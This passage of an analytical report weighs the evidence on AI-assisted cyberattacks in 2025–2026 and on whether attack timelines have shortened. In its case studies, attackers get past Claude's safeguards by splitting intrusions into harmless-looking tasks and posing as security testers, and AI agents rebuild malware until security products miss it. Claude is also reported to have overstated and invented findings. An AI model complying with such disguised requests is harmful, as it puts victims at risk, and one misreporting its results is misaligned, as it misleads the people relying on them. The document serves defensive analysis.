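A less famous case in Anthropic's September report is stronger evidence on that point. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, then used the exploit successfully against at least four victims. Anthropic could see the exploit being developed, so it didn't have to infer the model's role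 from the style of the code.

State groups have used AI to search for flaws on a large scale. In May, Google reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them, which would be impractical by hand. The Changsha operators went further, with agents that examined network equipment, guessed at flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies until something worked. In a month, one such process produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic called "possible" zero-days, which may not all work outside the laboratory. But the same operators had also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and validated them in their own tests.

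Many AI-written exploits fail. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two vulnerabilities. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

Otto also gave Google's count of zero-days that attackers had exploited. It reached 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI finding flaws for attackers, but it could also reflect better detection. The count doesn't show how anyone found the flaws, so it adds only a little to the evidence from the individual cases.

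### Evading detection

Attackers' use of AI to evade detection looked fairly unimpressive in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script whose developer wanted Gemini to rewrite it regularly, every hour in one version, so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The developer had switched off some features, and the script could not yet compromise a device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, malware that fetched part of its code from Gemini and ran it without saving a file that security software might find. It was apparently the work of one person or a small group and also seemed to be a proof of concept.

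Malware that reached real targets used a cruder method. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two programs from suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless AI-written code meant to hide the harmful part, and one checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. An attacker only has to ask a model for this kind of filler, and neither program called a model while running.

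The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products missed it. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by detecting their tools, since each new detection forced somebody to spend time rewriting one. Anthropic argued that, "at least in theory", AI has shifted this burden to defenders, because capable attackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. Anthropic did not report how long the rebuilt malware stayed hidden on victims' machines.

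Rewriting malware helps attackers most against security software that recognises known code. It helps less against software that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly downloading thousands of files. It is also irrelevant to many intrusions. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' computers for intruders, reported that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. The attackers had instead logged in with valid credentials or come through systems the victim trusted.

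AI can even make an attack easier to notice. The automated attack that CyberScoop's Otto reported in November left what the publication called "noisy forensic traces" because the attackers had chosen speed over stealth.

### Larger operations

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known case of attackers using AI to increase the scale of an operation. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

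The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually, and gave them to several instances of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. A person chose the target, and Claude then mapped its systems, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested an exploit. After a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The group used mostly ordinary open-source security tools.

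Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reported that people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each hacking attempt.

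Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Caution is also warranted because Anthropic was the only source for the campaign's details and could see only what happened through Claude. Its report named no victims and included no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. Anthropic said it derived the 80 to 90% figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not explain the calculation. The speed shows that nobody was typing each command, but older scanning tools are fast too.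 Without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 targets, it's hard to say how much AI contributed to the handful of break-ins.

Anthropic's 2026 report lists technical indicators for several cases. In July, Microsoft published its own account of a hotel Wi-Fi technique that the Russian espionage group had used. Anthropic wrote that the operating model from the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

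Some of the new operations were large. A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The number was that high as much because one provider held data for all of them as because the attacker used AI. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another criminal used similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days to seek access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to access it failed.

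Google has reported similar cases. According to CyberInsider, Google's autumn report described a criminal who used several cooperating agents to build and launch, in less than six hours, a large operation for stealing passwords and other credentials. Townsend (2026) also covered the report in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

On 16 November 2026 Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. The system, which Google named exploit_agent, monitors patches to widely used software, identifies the flaw each one fixes, and writes and launches an exploit. Its Russian-speaking operators seem to have targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education.

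Otto wrote that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, an article for The Hill, reported that Google had placed the threat at its "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both accounts can be right, because people built the tool and started it, but the attack apparently needed no human decisions once it was under way. Investigators found a configuration file that told its user where to enter the keys for AI services.

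### CrowdStrike's 89%

In February 2026, CrowdStrike wrote on its blog that it had observed 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. CrowdStrike worded this more loosely in the headline of its press release the same day, writing that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged by 89%.

These are different quantities. The blog counts attacks by groups that CrowdStrike regards as users of AI. If such a group asks a chatbot to translate one email and then carries out fifty attacks without any AI, all fifty could count. CrowdStrike didn't define "AI-enabled" in either place, so it's unclear how much AI a group must use to qualify. It also didn't give the number of attacks for either year.

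The figure could rise even if AI had no effect. Suppose 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and 20 of them use AI in the first year and 38 in the second. Attacks by groups that use AI rise from 200 to 380, or 90%, although every group is as active as before and the total is still 1,000. CrowdStrike may have avoided this problem by following the same groups through both years, but it did not say whether it did.

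CrowdStrike wrote that most of the groups that adopted AI increased their attack volume. But the growth may have come first, since a group that is expanding and has money to spend may be quicker to try new tools. A fair test would compare these groups with similar ones that did not adopt AI, and CrowdStrike published no such comparison. Some of the growth in its data also has other possible explanations. For example, incidents linked to North Korea rose by more than 130%, but North Korea has strong reasons to steal more cryptocurrency with or without AI.

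The examples in the press release are better evidence than the percentage. They include APT28's use of PROMPTSTEAL, which CrowdStrike calls LAMEHUG, and a criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster and erase the traces of its intrusions. North Korean operatives also used AI-generated personas to get inside companies in greater numbers, so AI could plausibly have increased the number of attacks in that case.

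The category "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" is also losing its meaning. Woollacott (2026) took the headline *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* from Google's researchers in September. If they are right, the category now includes all attacks.

### Is the threat exaggerated?

Some of the strongest reasons for doubt come from investigators who also publish the alarming cases. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Help Net Security, summarizing Mandiant's findings for 2025, called AI's role in attacks incremental. These were expert views shortly before OpenAI published its plan, and they were much calmer than Baker's foreword.

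John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in November that the new automated attacks do not use "groundbreaking methods". According to Mancini, he said that they exploit unfixed problems much faster and at much greater scale. Anthropic argued in September that too many commentators focus on AI-built exploits, when the larger risk is that attackers can carry out every step of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer people.

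This reply is partly convincing, because an attack can bring down a town council's unpatched server whether or not the method is original. But it also supports part of the sceptics' case. If the methods are old, then the old defences (patching, strong authentication, limits on what each account can reach) should still stop many of the attacks.

The other reply is that the doubts are out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which had seen no breakthroughs in February, reported an AI-built zero-day in May. By November it had titled its report *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). Anthropic has also changed its view of what makes an attacker dangerous. After studying banned accounts, it concluded that high-risk attackers are now distinguished by how well they combine AI models and tools into a working operation, rather than by technical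 skill. The cases of the undergraduates in Changsha and the lone hacktivist are consistent with that conclusion.

The sceptics are still right that nobody has shown how common such cases are. Google's analysts, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, choose which cases to write up, and Google used the November announcement to promote a product called AI Threat Defense. The published cases now show that criminals and spies use agents to break into organisations, but not how many attacks would have failed without AI.

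Anthropic's report supports OpenAI's remark that attackers can do real harm without the best models. The hackers Anthropic caught had used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it. Opus is still a strong model by most standards, though, so this is weaker evidence that weak models are enough.

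### The evidence in April 2026 and now

In the table, "strong" means investigators have tied AI to real attacks in several cases, "moderate" means there is one good case or several with important gaps, and "weak" means the evidence is mostly attempts and prototypes. The April column includes only what these investigators had published by the time of OpenAI's plan.

| Use | How attackers mainly use AI | Evidence in April 2026 | Evidence in December 2026 |
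|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | People ask for help; agents run some campaigns | Strong that attackers used AI; weak that it fooled more victims | Strong, now with a campaign that agents largely ran; still weak on whether more victims fall for it |
| Reconnaissance | People ask for help; agents search continuously; some malware calls a model | Strong for research on targets; moderate for automation | Strong for both |
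| Malware and exploits | People ask for help with code; agents search for flaws and test exploits | Strong for ordinary malware; weak for zero-day exploits | Strong for malware; moderate for zero-days, with one AI-assisted exploit successful against at least four websites |
| Evading detection | People ask for disguised code; agents rebuild malware that security products detect | Moderate: mostly prototypes, with some AI-written scripts that erased traces in real intrusions | Moderate: agents rebuilt malware for real operations, but nobody has reported how long it stayed hidden |
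| Larger operations | Agents carry out most steps against many targets | Moderate: one detailed campaign, from one source | Strong that it happens; weak on what share of attacks it accounts for |

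## What "time to respond" measures, and whether AI shortened it

Security companies that warn of faster attacks usually cite one of four measures. By April 2026, three had fallen substantially, while dwell time, the number of days an intruder goes unnoticed, had risen. OpenAI used none of them in its plan. They are still the best public evidence on whether defenders have less time to respond, but each covers a different part of an attack, and AI is only one possible cause of the changes.

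All four concern the speed of attacks, not the period in which defenders have stronger AI than most attackers, which OpenAI later called the defender's window.

### The four measures on one intrusion

Suppose a freight company's remote-access software has a vulnerability. On 1 March the software's maker releases a patch, which the freight company doesn't install. On 6 March a criminal exploits the flaw against another company, in the first known attack to use it. At 09:00 on 20 March a criminal group uses the flaw to get into one of the freight company's servers. Thirty seconds later the group's program installs a second group's remote-control tool, which gives that group access too. At 10:10 someone in the second group starts typing commands, and at 10:30 that person reaches another machine. The company's security team notices the intrusion on 26 March.

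The table shows the four measures for this intrusion, along with the real figures available when OpenAI published its plan. CrowdStrike published the breakout times. The other figures come from Google and Mandiant, as Kutscher and Help Net Security reported them.

| Measure | Starts | Stops | In the example | Real figures by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Release of the patch | First known exploitation anywhere | 5 days | Average of 63 days in 2018, -1 in 2024, about -7 in 2025 |
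| Hand-off time | First compromise | A second group has the access | 30 seconds | Median of over 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 |
| Breakout time | First foothold | Movement onto a second system | 90 minutes | Average of 48 minutes in 2024, 29 minutes in 2025; fastest 27 seconds |
| Dwell time | First compromise | Detection | 6 days | Median of 11 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 |

Time to exploit describes the flaw and doesn't show how long a particular victim had to respond. In the example, that time ended two weeks before anyone attacked the freight company, which had 19 days to install the patch. The hand-off took 30 seconds, but the second group then did nothing for over an hour. If a security team had removed the new tool during that hour, the attack would have been limited to one server.

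Dwell time falls when defenders get better at spotting intruders, but also when attackers finish quickly and announce themselves with a ransom note. In 44% of the ransomware cases covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers.

None of the four measures how long defenders take to act after they notice an intrusion. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two zero-days to take over the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers. The institute says that AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that, by the institute's own timings, it detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response, and needed another nine hours to contain the attack. The response was slow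 partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person. A company with a round-the-clock security team should do better, but the case shows that defenders can lose far more time after an alert than before it.

### Why time to exploit fell

Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, it was down to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. So 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, when AI agents could not yet do much hacking.

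A separate dataset has the same pattern. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper about AI agents and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, uses data from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that matches vulnerabilities with evidence of exploits. The July 2026 snapshot has 3,549 such pairs. The paper explicitly does not attribute the collapse in time between disclosure and exploitation to AI agents, because most of it happened between 2018 and 2023. It also warns against taking the newest values too literally, because the data record only whole days. A flaw that attackers exploit a few hours after its disclosure counts as zero, so a median of exactly zero is partly a result of rounding.

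Mandiant's average of -7 days is possible even if attackers first exploit most flaws after the patch is released. Suppose they first exploit five flaws at -60, -10, 5, 10 and 20 days from the patch's release. The average is -7 days, but the median is 5, and a company that installs every patch within four days would be safe from the three attacks that came after the patch. The average is negative only because attackers had been secretly exploiting one flaw for two months before its patch.

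The average can mislead in the other direction too. In 2023 it was still positive, at five days, although 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant studied were zero-days. Attackers had therefore begun exploiting most of them before a patch existed, but a few late cases pulled the average up.

The other 41 vulnerabilities are more informative for a company deciding how quickly to patch. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reported that attackers exploited 12% of these (about 5) within a day, 29% (about 12) within a week and 56% (about 23) within a month. A company that installed each patch within a week would have fixed about 29 of the 41 before the first known attack.

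Several things besides faster attackers can lower the average:

- A larger share of zero-days. The share was 61 or 62% in the years before 2023 and 70% in 2023. CPO Magazine noted that this may partly reflect better detection of attacks that used to go unseen.
- Earlier evidence. Investigators often learn only the month or quarter in which exploitation began, and they may later find older traces. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, describe criminals who exploited flaws in Oracle's business software as early as 9 August 2025, with suspicious activity going back to 10 July. Choosing the earlier date moves the start by 30 days. In the example with five flaws, a change of that size to a single flaw would take the average from -7 to -13.
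- Slower patches. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw and its maker takes ten days longer to fix it, the time to exploit falls by ten days, although the attackers have done nothing new.

The number of zero-days doesn't explain the recent fall either. Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the average went below zero in a year with fewer zero-days, 2024. For 2025, they mostly describe a change in who supplies and shares exploits. For the first time, they attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups. They also thought Chinese groups had become better at sharing exploits with one another, which would shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by many groups. They expected AI to speed up the discovery of flaws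 and the writing of exploits, but that was a forecast for 2026.

### Exploitation in 2026

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NIST and two universities, provides some early evidence on that forecast. It compares the capabilities of AI systems against a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 catalogued vulnerabilities. The researchers found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs over ten years old became several times more common. But neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to fix had shifted noticeably.

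This is probably the best evidence against the claim that AI has already cut the time defenders have to patch. It comes from people without a security product to sell, and it covers far more flaws than any one company's cases. Public records miss attacks that nobody has discovered or reported, and 2026 is not over, so the data could miss a change late in the year. A doubling of disclosures also matters, because a team with twice as many flaws to patch has less time for each one even if attackers are no quicker.

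CrowdStrike's figures sound more alarming. In a blog post on its *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that, among flaws with a public proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the proof's release. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates a flaw, and attackers can often copy it. On 29 April, the day OpenAI published its plan, a researcher released one for a Linux flaw. By the next day CrowdStrike was seeing the exploit widely, though about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours involved testing based on the public code. It found activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the disclosure.

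Attackers can copy published code quickly without AI, and CrowdStrike wrote in the same post that the pattern "predates the emergence of frontier AI models". It expected those models to shorten the timelines further. CrowdStrike (2026) was less careful in the headline material of the press release for the same report, where it wrote that attackers "operationalize AI to exploit vulnerabilities within hours". The blog post should carry more weight, since CrowdStrike gives the measurement there and says how old the trend is.

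### How fast AI can write an exploit

AI could shorten time to exploit most directly by speeding up the writing of exploits. The usual human benchmark is a RAND Corporation study, which *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites as finding that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop, though times varied widely.

AI agents can do part of this job in well under an hour. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether they could reproduce known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by producing something that triggers each one. Agents attempted each flaw once in each of two configurations, Medium and XHigh. Medium averaged 33.8 minutes and $4.70 per case, including failed attempts. XHigh averaged 19.3 minutes and $4.00, and its slowest success took 33.9 minutes. Failures could cost much more. One Medium run cost $31.30, and some failures lasted about five hours.

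The 19-minute and 22-day figures measure different tasks, so the ratio between them, more than a thousand to one, doesn't show how much faster attacks have become. Triggering a flaw may only crash the machine. A working exploit has to give the attacker something useful, such as control of the system, and usually has to get past protections. The agents also started with a flaw that had already been found and fixed. The study is good evidence that one slow step has become fast, but weaker evidence that the whole job has.

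*Aftershock* (2026) tested something closer to the full task by having an agent build exploits for Android phones from known Linux kernel flaws. The prompts described only the environment, tools and goal, with no advice on how to exploit a kernel. The study concluded that current processes for disclosing flaws and getting fixes to phones are too slow and not comprehensive enough to keep pace with automated exploit development.

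The agent failed on three flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable, using up its budget without producing an exploit that passed an independent check. The study suggests that the agent may not have known some of the techniques, such as those for flaws that depend on precise timing. But agents vary from run to run, and an attacker could add expert advice or try again, so the results are better read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

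These experiments show that AI can make exploit writing faster. That would bring attacks sooner only if writing exploits was what delayed attackers, and for many flaws it probably wasn't. A 2023 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency found that exploits for certain critical flaws were usually widely available on criminal forums within a week of the patch. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites this finding. Mandiant's analysts also found no consistent link in 2023 between when an exploit was published and when attackers began using it. They knew of no attacks on 72% of that year's vulnerabilities that had a public exploit or proof of concept.

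Two flaws from that study show where AI could save attackers time. Attackers quickly exploited one in a WordPress payment plugin because it was simple and easy to automate. One in Fortinet's VPN software took them much longer, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they had to get past several protections and work through the product's custom cryptography. AI would have saved them little time on the plugin but might have saved them weeks on the Fortinet flaw. If agents get good at such work, defenders will have less time to respond to the hard-to-exploit flaws that used to give them more. Google's November case, in which the system called exploit_agent turned new patches into attacks on French websites, suggests that at least one group already uses AI this way in real attacks.

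### Breakout time

CrowdStrike (2025) defines breakout time as the time an adversary takes to move from the first compromised machine to another in the same organisation. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives the company's averages for intrusions by criminal groups as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

CrowdStrike described the latest change, from 48 minutes to 29, as "a 65% increase in speed". This is correct, because 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65, but the time itself fell by about 40%, not 65%.

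The record of 27 seconds, down from 51 seconds a year earlier, is less informative than the average. It comes from a single intrusion, and a company that watches more intrusions each year will tend to see more extreme cases even if nothing else changes.

In February 2026 CrowdStrike attributed the shorter average to AI. Adam Meyers, who runs its work on adversaries, gave Palmer another explanation a few months later. Meyers said that for about 18 months criminals had been "logging in rather than hacking in". An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee and has the same access as that employee, without first having to install malware and gain higher privileges. Sophos (2026), another security company, traced 67% of the incidents it investigated in 2025 to weaknesses in identity, such as stolen passwords and missing multifactor authentication.

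Stolen passwords could account for much of the fall, and AI may have helped criminals steal or use them. The timing is also consistent with AI having some effect. The average fell by about 26% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, the year attackers started using agents. But CrowdStrike did not compare intrusions that involved AI with similar ones that didn't, so AI's share of the fall is unknown.

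CrowdStrike has since withdrawn its most dramatic evidence, the 27-second case. According to Columbus, chief executive George Kurtz admitted at the company's conference in September 2026 that he had wrongly described it as an attack at machine speed. He now attributed it to "human speed with better tools", which may have included AI, and said the measure was finished. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018 and is now moving away from it, but its executives have not agreed on a replacement.

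### Hand-offs and dwell time

Hand-off time changed the most of the four measures, and AI affected it the least. In 2022, a group that broke into a company would typically advertise the access on a criminal forum and wait for a buyer. By 2025, many such groups were working directly with a partner and installing the partner's malware or network tunnels during the first infection, which left almost no interval to measure. Kovacs reported that the process was often automated, but this doesn't require AI, because a short script can install two programs in a row and criminals have had scripts for decades.

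So the fall from over eight hours to 22 seconds reflects a change in how criminals do business. It also applies only to hand-offs, which Mandiant saw in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

A routine malware alert may now mean that a ransomware group already has access, but defenders usually have more than 22 seconds to respond. According to Mandiant, the second group can choose when to use its access. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the earliest activity by the second group, which later destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware. That is not long, but a security team that takes minor alerts seriously could use the time to respond.

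Dwell time doesn't fit the argument that everything is speeding up. Kovacs put Mandiant's median at 146 days in 2015. It was 16 days in 2022 and 10 in 2023, according to Mandiant (2024), and then rose to 11 and 14 over the next two years. Mandiant attributed the latest rise to the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both kinds of intruder want to stay, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, malware for network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, lasted 393 days on average.

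In 2025, organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days to do so. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 in 2024.

AI could also have contributed to the longer dwell times. CrowdStrike found that North Korean operatives used AI-generated personas to get more people into companies, and each additional case pushes the median up. Mandiant did not make this connection, so it is only a possibility, but it shows why "time to respond" can't be described as simply getting shorter or longer. A company may have an hour to act against a ransomware group in its network, but four months to act against a spy and still never notice the intrusion.

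### What investigators concluded about 2025

Overall, Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", a verdict Kutscher repeated when announcing the figures. It wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Sophos, which also investigates break-ins, reached a similar view in *Nowhere, man* (2026), finding that AI had not transformed practical defence despite the hype.

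This verdict concerns why breaches happened, and AI can speed up an attack without being the reason it succeeded. Mandiant itself wrote that attackers were using AI for productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, mostly in the early stages of an attack. Time saved in those stages shortens the attacker's preparation. Of the four measures, only time to exploit captures this, and only in some cases.

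Still, these conclusions came from people who had spent the year investigating hacked networks, and OpenAI published its plan only weeks after Mandiant's report. The evidence in April 2026 suggests that criminals' attacks had become faster, that the main known causes were stolen passwords, closer cooperation among criminals and a market for exploits, and that AI had also contributed, though nobody had measured how much.

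### AI agents and the pace of intrusions in 2026

The evidence from later in 2026 is stronger, because investigators could watch agents working inside networks. CrowdStrike described an attacker who used two AI agents, one to choose tasks and one to carry them out, to compromise at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. In one network, the defences blocked an agent's attempt to reach the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. Twenty-nine seconds later, the agent tried another route, through a database system. Within another 17 minutes, it had extracted five password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse.

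This is a more useful example than the 27-second breakout. The defence had worked, and in the past that might have gained the security team time while a human attacker worked out what to do next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists moving between machines and gaining higher privileges among the slow parts of an attack, because they need a person at a keyboard. An agent removes that delay. Meyers told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds.

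Amazon recorded something similar in July on a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers. An agent completed a full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds without any syntax errors, and could respond to what it found in under half a second. No security team was trying to stop it, though, so the time is closer to a best case for the attacker than to a typical break-in.

*AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on a case from Unit 42, the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks, in which agents helped an attacker do weeks of intrusion work in less than ten hours. In February, the company had said that attackers in its fastest cases needed only 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, four times faster than a year earlier. Some of those attackers may have used AI too, but a simple theft with a stolen password can be over long before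 an agent finishes a complicated intrusion. AI may shorten defenders' time to respond more in complicated attacks, which used to last for weeks, than in the fastest ones.

Microsoft's annual report from October fits that interpretation. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, the report found that AI had cut the time for finding passwords, moving between machines and extracting data from "days to minutes", but had added no new methods of attack. This describes stages of an attack, not an average over all of them, so it can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes.

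These attacks are also becoming more frequent, at least among those CrowdStrike sees. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reported that the company had tracked 26 adversaries using agents in 30 days. By 21 October, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of the year as in all of the first half. Without the underlying counts, it's impossible to say whether these intrusions are now a large share of the total or still a small one.

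### Who does the timing

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they time, which affects what reaches the headlines. CrowdStrike's press release on its *Threat Hunting Report* is a clear example. Mandiant also profits when companies worry about attacks, so its modest verdict on AI is more believable for going somewhat against its interest.

The choice of cases probably affects these figures more than the companies' interest in selling their services. Mandiant's numbers cover the targeted attacks it investigated, and SecurityWeek (2024) cautioned that they do not provide complete or accurate global statistics. An organisation has much more reason to hire outside investigators when it finds a spy after a year than when it stops an intruder within minutes. Mandiant's median dwell time for 2023 was 10 days, but Secureworks, another security company,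 reported that its own average had dropped that year from 4.5 days to less than 24 hours. Secureworks thought this was likely because criminals wanted to lower their chance of detection. Both companies' figures could be correct, because they were called to different kinds of attack and Mandiant used a median while Secureworks used an average.

Comparing intrusions with and without AI, using one company's cases and similar victims, would better show whether AI shortened the time to respond than another year of averages. CrowdStrike may be close to having the data, since it now counts intrusions by agents separately. But it was able to study the four campaigns in its October report, including the Argentine one, because the attackers had left their agents' files in open directories on the internet. It would be harder to tell whether more careful attackers had used AI.

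## How long defenders can expect to have better AI than attackers

When OpenAI wrote about time in its April plan, it mostly meant the months before attackers have AI as good as the defenders' best. OpenAI did not estimate how long this lead would last, but researchers have since measured something close to it. In 2026, the best open-weight models had about the same cyber skills as the best closed models of four to eight months earlier. (People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls.)

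### Two premises that pull in different directions

On page 3 of the plan, OpenAI gave two reasons for hurrying. The first was that attackers don't need frontier models, because capable mid-tier ones "can provide meaningful operational advantage", though OpenAI did not write that attackers had already gained such an advantage. The second was that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly".

On page 5, OpenAI sounded less definite about how quickly competitors in hostile countries would copy these capabilities, calling rapid copying a "long-term risk."

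Each premise is a reason to hurry, but one makes the other less important. Having better models than attackers protects people only against attacks that mid-tier models can't carry out. If a mid-tier model is enough to steal a hospital's patient records, the hospital is already in danger, and it makes little difference whether open-weight models reach the frontier in four months or fourteen.

Mid-tier models may be enough for much defensive work too. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes tests that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed well against two stronger closed models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, advised organisations to use capable, cheaper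 models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems.

The premises are compatible if attacks vary in difficulty. Almost any recent model can write a convincing phishing email, but writing an exploit for a well-protected web browser may require a frontier model. Defenders then lose their lead on each kind of attack at a different time, when attackers can get a model good enough to carry it out.

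### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for what attackers can get, because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. To measure how far they lag behind closed models, researchers usually give both the same tests, match an open model with a closed one that scored about as well, and count the months between their releases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, are government bodies that do much of this work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps an index of models' cyber skills. The table shows five results from these three organisations. The earliest, from CAISI (2026), was published two days after OpenAI's plan. The others come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mantell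 and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Source | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months, across five fields |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on short tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 months; just under 7 months |
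| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| 23 October | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, counted back from October |
| 8 December | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

The eight-month lag is the longest in the table, but CAISI based it on tests in five fields, only one of which was cyber. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as good as closed models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

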